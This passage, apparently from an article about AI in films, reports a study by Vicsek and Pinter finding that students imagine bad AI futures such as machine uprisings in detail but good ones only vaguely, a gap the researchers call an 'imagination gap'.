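The films also leave out futures that people might want. Vicsek and Pinter asked their students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. Many could describe machine uprisings and dictatorships in detail, but their good futures were mostly vague or close to the present, with smarter homes and robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it could make it harder for the public to debate what AI should be for. One student wanted more stories about good futures, so that people would develop technology for a future they had chosen instead of constantly adapting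 to whatever came next.
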